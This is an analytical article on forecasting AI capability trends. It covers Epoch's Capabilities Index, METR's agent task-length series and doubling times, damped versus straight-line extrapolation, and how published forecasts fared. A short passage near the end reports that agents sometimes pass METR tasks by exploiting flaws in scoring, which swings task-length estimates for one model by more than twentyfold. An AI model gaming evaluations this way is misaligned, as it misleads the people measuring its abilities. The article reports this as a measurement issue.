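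Each model has one capability, its ECI score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from known test results. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise over time is not built into the index.

A simplified example shows how a model's score on one test can be used to place a new test on the same scale. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model that scores 72% on it has a capability of about 150. Suppose this model scores 20% on a new test with the same slope. The new test's difficulty is then 150 + 1.39 ÷ 0.21, or 156.6. A later model that scores 50% on the new test has a capability of 156.6, even if it was never tested on ARC-AGI. In practice the slope of the new test is also unknown,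 so Epoch needs results from several models.

Ho and colleagues, who introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They used ordinary least squares with a mild penalty on extreme values, while Epoch's current version is Bayesian and gives a range for each model. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no margin of error, and the range for every other model describes its position relative to them.

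### What the scale assumes

A single number summarizes a model's capabilities fairly well but hides differences between its skills. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' fitted scores accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A forecast of the ECI is therefore a poor guide to results on a benchmark that depends heavily on one skill. Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

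The scale also treats a ten-point gain as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs, but people may not experience it that way. Ho and colleagues estimated the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit on their scale and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6, although many users found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that users noticed the later step less because several models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they warn that their early data are sparse.

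A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did, so the data don't show which shape is right. The choice matters for forecasting because the two shapes could stretch parts of the scale differently, and a trend that is straight on one scale might bend on the other.

The choice of benchmarks moderately affected the estimated yearly gain. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the gain was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also checked whether companies had trained their models to do well on particular tests. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which companies had published results than on other benchmarks. This difference equals less than three months' progress and was not statistically significant.

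Near-zero scores on new benchmarks are a problem for the index too. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. If later models do well on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty falls, and the index scores of models already tested on it can change too.

### A forecast from GPT-5

GPT-5 set the ECI record at 150 on 7 August 2025. Epoch scored Astra at 167 when OpenAI released it 13 months later. The table shows forecasts for Astra's release date that start from GPT-5 and use different growth rates.

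| Basis for the growth rate | Points per year | Straight line | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's rate after April 2024 | 15 | 166 | 164 |
| Reasoning-model records up to GPT-5 | 14 | 165 | 163 |
| All records from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 12.4 | 163 | 162 |
| Epoch's rate before April 2024 | 8.3 | 159 | 158 |

The straight-line forecast at 15 points a year was about 1 point too low, while the forecast using the pace from before the break was 8 points too low. Damping made every forecast worse, but by no more than 2 points, which is less than the margin of error of a typical score. For example, Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, the record holder before Astra, a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

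The result at 15 points a year is partly circular, because Epoch estimated that rate from data up to December 2025, including several records set after GPT-5. The next two rows of the table avoid this by leaving out all later models. A line through the six reasoning models that had set records by August 2025 still gives 165, but to draw it, a forecaster had to recognise that reasoning models had started a new trend. A forecaster who missed this and fitted a single line to all records since GPT-4 would have forecast 163, about 2 points lower.

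Even these two rows use scores that nobody had in August 2025, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 161.0 in one edition of the data to 162.5 in a later one, and Gemini 3 Pro's has fallen from 154.0 to 153.1. GPT-5's has stayed at 150 because Epoch fixes it there. These revisions are small compared with a year's growth but about as large as the differences between the better forecasts in the table.

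Epoch's trend line of September 2026 is a cleaner but shorter test. It used data as of 1 September, and the last record in the fit was Fable 5's in June. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September, the day of Astra's release, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8, which contains Astra's score. No model set a record in the twelve weeks between Fable 5 and Astra, so at the end of August the record was about 2.5 points below the line. A forecaster could have mistaken this gap between releases for a slowdown.

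Ho and colleagues ran a similar test from an earlier date, fitting a line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024 and comparing it with the following year's results. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models. The forecast was slightly too low, and adding sparse data from before 2023 made it lower still. The forecast starting from GPT-5 was also too low, and damping would have increased the error in both cases.

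### From benchmark scores to agents

Ho and colleagues also tested whether benchmark results can predict how well models do as agents. They took the models that METR had tested, used a random 60% of them to relate capability to the logarithm of task length, and then predicted task length for the rest. Their combined scale accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science test. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

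SWE-bench Verified scores predicted models' task lengths less accurately than a forecast that gave every model the average, even though the benchmark, like most of METR's tasks, tests software work. FrontierMath scores accounted for 97% of the variation in task length, but only about ten models were in both datasets, so such a close fit could easily be luck.

This test was easier than forecasting because the random split allowed data from later models to be used to predict results for earlier ones. The result supports using a combined index to estimate the task length of a model that METR has not yet tested. Forecasting task length a year or more ahead would also require predicting the index and assuming that its relation to task length stays the same.

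## Agent task length: one series, several doubling times

METR measures task length by giving AI agents tasks that people have also done. Its results up to November 2025 give a doubling time of 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The choice of start year changes a forecast far more than damping does. Even the 89-day rate underpredicted the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which set a record in February 2026, though the forecast fell within that model's very wide margin of error. The best agents have since come so close to solving all of METR's tasks that the series can hardly measure further growth.

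### From human times to a 50% point

To estimate how long tasks take humans, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates the time. The professionals know as little about the project as the agent does, so according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need less time.

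An agent typically attempts each task six to eight times. METR then fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, values close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent should succeed on 40% of 24-hour tasks, 80% of 71-minute tasks and 98% of one-minute tasks.

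METR fits one curve to a model's results on all the tasks, so failures on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. In March 2026, METR tested this by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's estimated task length fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results, because the curve could drop more steeply.

The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the record holder when METR first published the series, has a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and on none that take two to four hours. The fitted curve put the task length at which the model succeeds half the time at 59 minutes, and METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

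METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's task length against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Ge and colleagues later challenged that forecast with their logistic curve.

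The doubling time is known more precisely than the task length for any one model, because an error that shifts every model's task length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and took into account the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make task lengths 2.3 times too high or too low. The analysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time.

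### Three fit windows

METR revised its measurements in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR re-estimated the task lengths of 14 models on the revised set and kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The next table shows the doubling times for three fit windows and extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's task length of 320 minutes in November 2025 to a working month of 167 hours.

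| Start of fit window | Doubling time | Growth per year | One month, straight line | One month, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 | April 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 | April 2027 |

Changing the fit window moves the straight-line date by 17 months, while damping moves each date by two to nine months. The shorter windows also contain few models. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

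New tasks can change the doubling time even when the models stay the same. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The revised task set lowered the task lengths of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different things. In March 2026, METR made a correction that mainly lowered recent models' task lengths, which partly offset this effect.

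Other evidence supports the faster rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that task length was doubling every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and software. Ho and colleagues converted their combined benchmark scale into task length and got a doubling time of four to five months. Extending that trend gives a task length of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

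Part of the fast growth since 2023 may still be due to the tasks used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and the best models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024. But growth stayed fast afterwards, with task length rising from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 113 days. A forecaster at the end of 2025 therefore had good reason to expect faster growth than the long-run rate, though not necessarily a doubling every 89 days.

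### Forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and METR's corrected estimate of its task length is 11 hours 59 minutes. The next table compares forecasts of that figure from two earlier models.

The first row uses a doubling time of 207 days, midway between the long-run estimates of 196 and 218 days from different versions of METR's data. The second uses four months, because Kwa and colleagues found signs that task length was doubling every three to five months from 2024. At the time, the evidence for that faster rate came from only six models.

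| Starting model | Doubling time | Straight line | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | 207 days | 3.2 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | 4 months | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 196 days | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 131 days | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 89 days | 9.4 | 8.9 |

Every forecast is too low, and damping makes each one worse. Extrapolating the long-run trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a forecast that is too low by a factor of almost four. Accepting the early evidence of a break in the trend more than doubles the forecast, leaving it too low by a factor of 1.7, whereas damping lowers the forecast by less than a fifth.

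The forecasts from Opus 4.5 reach only 73 days ahead, too short to show much about damping. The measurements are also too uncertain to show which fit window was best. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, which contains all three forecasts with and without damping. The interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. A forecast that starts from those two values instead of 320 minutes, with an 89-day doubling time, ranges from 5 to 21.5 hours.

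METR's estimate from its private tasks alone, 7 hours 11 minutes, would even reverse the ranking, making the 196-day forecast one of the two closest. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.6 passed every time.

The starting values come from January's table, before the March correction to the method, but the outcome includes that correction. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's task length by the full 20%, forecasts that start from that value would also fall by 20%, and the best of them would be 7.5 hours instead of 9.4.

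The long-run trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly too slow, since its forecast is below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. But fitting a new trend to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 alone would be a mistake. Task length rose 2.2-fold between them, or one doubling every 62 days, which is faster than in any of the fit windows. Before Opus 4.6 came out, one of the measure's main authors warned in a January note on its limitations that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

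### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The group argues that an agent needs fewer new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. It also argues that an AI as capable as people at everything would have no maximum task length, and exponential growth never reaches that point. And if AI speeds up AI research, progress should accelerate.

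If the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes a share s less time than the one before, then:

days needed for n doublings = D × (1 − (1 − s)^n) ÷ s

As n grows, this approaches D ÷ s, so task length becomes infinite after a finite time. If the first doubling from Opus 4.5 takes 131 days and s = 10%, agents reach one-month tasks in May 2027, only four months earlier than on the straight line. Task length then becomes infinite in June 2029, 1,310 days after Opus 4.5, when the straight line has reached about 5,500 hours, or less than three working years.

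This result comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. The date of infinite task length depends only on D and s, so it would stay the same if METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 were ten times too high. Reducing s from 10% to 5% moves the date from 2029 to 2033, and a few noisy measurements can't distinguish between those values. The group would reply that infinite task length is a sensible description of an AI that no longer fails because a task is long. That makes an accelerating curve reasonable in principle, but it doesn't determine s.

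In METR's original analysis, which covered models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. But those data end before most of the recent faster growth. In the later re-analysis of METR's data, accelerating curves fitted about as well as an exponential.

Replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter noted that *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve reached four hours at the end of 2025 for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. GPT-5, released that August, reached 25 minutes at that success rate. Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes the following February, so the curve was more than three times too high. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with a constant doubling time of 131 days gives 65 minutes for that February. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so this close match is weaker evidence than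 it looks, but the 80% results gave no reason to prefer the accelerating curve.

More recent evidence supports the idea that AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute.

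In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. But he adds that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. As with reasoning models, it matters whether the trend jumped once or became steeper, and outsiders can't tell which because the newest models in METR's analysis are unreleased. A single rise in pace also differs from the accelerating curve, in which the pace keeps rising.

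In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's series greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. He says that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

The data support his point about the level of ability better than his point about growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore perhaps two or three hours, far below METR's figures for the best models. But in March the agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. At these lower success rates, task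 length more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, although OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

A forecaster could reconcile these results by expecting task length in real work to be shorter than METR's figure but to grow at the same rate, which would delay each milestone by a fixed time. For example, if task length in real work is an eighth of METR's figure and both double every 131 days, real work reaches any given task length 13 months later.

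### The end of the scale

METR can locate an agent's 50% point only if the agent fails enough of the longer tasks. In January 2026 its collection had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. By February, METR (2026) was calling the collection "now nearly saturated".

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set the next record with a task length of at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours), but only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

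Extended from Opus 4.5, the 89-day trend reaches 16 hours in mid-April 2026, or at the end of April with φ = 0.9. The 131-day trend reaches it in June and the 196-day trend in October. The Mythos result is therefore only weak evidence for the fastest rate, because all these forecasts for early May lie within the model's interval.

Cheating adds uncertainty. Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in its scoring, and METR rescores the attempts it catches. When few tasks are hard enough to separate the best models, these scoring decisions can determine the result. METR's June 2026 estimates of task length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores cheating. Even if task length doubled every 89 days, it would take more than 13 months to grow that much.

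A forecaster can't treat such values like earlier ones. Recording every model beyond the limit as 16 hours would create an artificial plateau and make a damping parameter fitted to the series too low. Using the highest estimates would create an artificial acceleration. A value of "at least 16 hours" can help rule out forecasts of slow growth, but it can't show whether growth continued at the old rate or sped up.

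METR released a new version on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

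Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in tasks that a computer can check may therefore be a poor guide to progress on research that people have to judge.

Longer tasks can measure stronger models, but adding them changes the method again, as January's revision did. Before appending November's values to January's, a forecaster should check how much the new tasks change the estimates for older models.

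## How the three approaches and their users fared after 2019

Hindcasts from the AI series slightly favour damping over straight lines, and both over restarting the trend after a supposed break. But dropping one forecast or changing one growth rate changes which approach does best. People who published forecasts in advance mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Few of them used a formula, so their low forecasts are little evidence for or against damping.

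### Seven hindcasts in one table

Each cell gives a forecast and, in brackets, its log error, which is positive if the forecast was too high and negative if it was too low. An error of +0.30 means the forecast was twice the actual value. For prices, a negative error means the forecast price fell too far. Errors for the ECI are in points because its zero point is arbitrary. The average is the geometric mean of the three forecasts, or the ordinary mean for the ECI.

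| Series and starting point | Months ahead | Straight line | φ = 0.9 | Breakpoint-aware | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP), GPT-3, May 2020 | 34 | 7 × 10^25 (+0.52) | 2.5 × 10^25 (+0.10) | 8 × 10^23 (−1.40) | 1.1 × 10^25 (−0.26) | 2 × 10^25 |
| Compute (FLOP), Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 19 | 7 × 10^26 (+0.15) | 5 × 10^26 (0.00) | 4.9 × 10^26 (−0.01) | 5.6 × 10^26 (+0.05) | 5 × 10^26 |
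| Price, GPT-3 level, December 2023 | 10 | $0.017 (−0.62) | $0.021 (−0.52) | $0.015 (−0.68) | $0.017 (−0.61) | $0.07 |
| Price, GPT-3.5 level, December 2023 | 10 | $0.055 (−0.10) | $0.071 (+0.01) | $0.22 (+0.50) | $0.095 (+0.13) | $0.07 |
| Price, GPT-4 level, December 2023 | 10 | $4.58 (+0.32) | $5.16 (+0.37) | $4.58 (+0.32) | $4.77 (+0.34) | $2.19 |
| ECI, GPT-5, August 2025 | 13 | 163 (−4) | 162 (−5) | 165 (−2) | 163 (−4) | 167 |
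| Task length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 11 | 3.2 hours (−0.57) | 2.8 hours (−0.63) | 7.1 hours (−0.23) | 4.0 hours (−0.48) | 12 hours |

The straight-line forecasts use long records. Compute grew 6.9-fold a year in the record up to 2020 and 5.3-fold a year in the one from 2010 to 2024, and task length doubled every 207 days. The breakpoint-aware forecasts use the pace after a presumed change. For compute, that pace is one doubling every two years in the forecast from GPT-3, the near-standstill Lyzhov saw after 2018, and 4.2-fold a year in the forecast from Gemini Ultra. The breakpoint-aware forecasts use only 2023 data for prices, only reasoning models for the ECI, and a four-month doubling time for task length.

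The next table averages the size of the log errors, with compute, prices and task length counting equally and the ECI left out.

| Hindcasts included | Straight line | φ = 0.9 | Breakpoint-aware | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Without the GPT-3 row | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3 row with the 3.2-fold growth of all notable models | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

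In the top row, the damped forecasts and the average of the three approaches tie for best. Without the GPT-3 hindcast, the breakpoint-aware forecasts go from worst to best. If that hindcast uses the growth rate of all notable models instead of the frontier rate, the straight-line forecasts do best. A forecaster in 2020 could have defended either rate.

The direction of the errors is more informative than the ranking. Straight-line forecasts overestimated growth in compute and underestimated growth in the ECI and task length, while their price errors went both ways. Damping reduced the error in four of the seven rows and increased it in three. Averaging gave no special protection against error, because in four rows the three forecasts were all too high or all too low, so their average was too.

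OpenAI's 2018 compute line is not in the table because it started before 2019. Its log error of 3.7 by GPT-4's release would outweigh everything else in the table.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that for June 2022 they expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the actual best was 50.3%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the upper tails of the forecast distributions.

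They also slightly underestimated progress on a video benchmark, but overestimated it on a test of whether image-recognition models can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

The MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and forecasters had almost no earlier results from which to draw a trend. They expected more than 50% by June 2025, but the score reached that level three years earlier. Steinhardt paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

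The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google published on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which were well within his forecast distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles respectively. He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each might add. This method of forecasting from causes fits none of the three approaches.

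The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had publicly called their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% too low, because combining two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put 172 questions to 169 people. Some were experts in AI, climate, biology or nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions. By September 2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

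| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants overestimated progress in both of the climate technologies the institute describes, so a general habit of damping trends would not explain all their errors. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

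The institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

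This comparison is the closest thing in the AI forecasting record to an M competition, but it pools all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how straight-line extrapolation would have done on the AI questions alone. Many of the 38 were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

### Surveys and panels since 2024

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were more bullish than the superforecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

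| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

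The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, in good part because some people answered late. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast made before that announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the target date.

Some forecasters expected the SWE-bench Verified score to climb quickly to about 90% and then saturate, but it stayed below that level. Forecasts for Cybench were too low, partly because some respondents judged the test hard and didn't extrapolate its past scores.

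The revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Forecasters also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold. Applying their growth rate to the correct starting value gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. Many respondents wrote that they had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, and damping that trend would have made their forecasts less accurate.

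In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel of 339 experts. The median forecasts from its 2025 and 2026 panels were that the best task length at 80% reliability would be 3.4 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours in May. Reaching the medians would require growth of only 10 to 13% in the remaining seven months, whereas a doubling every 131 days would give roughly 10 hours. The forecasts will probably prove too low, though changes to METR's tasks may make them harder to score.

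### AI 2027 and Cotra's predictions

*AI 2027* is the main example of a published forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted in the scenario. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

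The 65% depends on how the group averaged its grades. It first combined predictions of the same kind, because 7 of the 15 were about compute. Averaging all 15 grades individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project points out that the grade for how much AI speeds up AI research may be too harsh, because the scenario had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. The speed-up could have grown substantially during the year and still ended below the forecast.

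Task length grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, but that graph contained an error. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's underlying model. The published forecast's grade is 0.66, because readers in April 2025 saw the graph, while the 1.04 figure is evidence about the model. The model's trajectory also reaches three working weeks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, about 34 times the expert panels' median.

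In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for METR's task length at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In March, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and calculated what trends fitted to different periods would have implied in January.

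| Fit window | Doubling time | Implied task length, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised her forecast to 24 because growth might have sped up. She later thought she would have done better to fit only the latest year. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos in May supports her view that the long-run trend was too slow, but it doesn't distinguish 24 hours from 43 or 54.

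She also forecast an ECI record of 169 by adding about a year's growth to Gemini 3 Pro's 154. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, close to that trend. She forecast $110 billion for the annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion.

Cotra's ten other predictions were about tasks AI might manage by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August. AI systems had completed a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. They could probably make a simple visual novel from a short prompt, but had not planned a wedding. Cotra found it unclear whether they could write a publishable mathematics paper, because they had proved new results but might not explain them well enough.

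Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply about five successes by December, or three by mid-August if they came at an even pace. Two clear successes, one probable success and one ambiguous result are consistent with a speed-up but are weak evidence of its size. She adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

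### Damping or caution

A forecast can be low without being damped. Whether Cotra's forecast of 24 hours looks damped or accelerated depends on which trend the reader thinks she started from. Measured from about 5 hours, it assumes 73% of the logarithmic growth implied by the trend since 2024, but 32% more than the trend since 2019 implies. She did not use a damping formula.

The tournament and panel medians are even harder to classify. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance might have discounted a trend, or might never have drawn one. These failures are evidence against caution about AI benchmarks, but only indirect evidence against multiplying a fitted trend by φ.

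Few published forecasts include an explicit slowdown. Epoch AI's 2022 compute projection did, but the projected slowdown had hardly begun by the time of Grok 4. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in compute and research staff to slow. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The expected slowdown moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, so nobody can score the forecast yet.

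### How much the record can bear

Damping beat the straight line in four of the seven hindcasts, about what chance would give. The hindcasts are also not independent. Two of the price series end at the same model's price. Reasoning models raised both the ECI and task length, so those two rows largely record one event. A fair count might be three separate tests: compute after GPT-3, price competition in 2024, and the arrival of reasoning models.

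None of the seven extends three years ahead, although damping matters most over longer horizons. The five-year compute hindcast to Grok 4 favoured damping when it used the frontier growth rate, but it starts from the same model as the table's first row, so it adds little independent evidence.

The choice of questions also affects the score. Organisers pick benchmarks that current models fail but that people expect to matter, and companies then work to improve on them. Interest in tests where progress is slower, like the one with altered images, may fade. Long-range predictions often can't be graded. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027, and finds three on track, one wrong, and four either open or too early to grade.

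Of the three approaches, breakpoint-aware forecasting benefits most from hindsight. In 2024, Epoch AI dated the slowdown in frontier compute to 2018, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019. A forecaster looking for the same break in 2020 would have had little data from after it, and the AlphaGo models distorted much of that data. The ECI row also relies on hindsight, because it treats reasoning models as a separate group.

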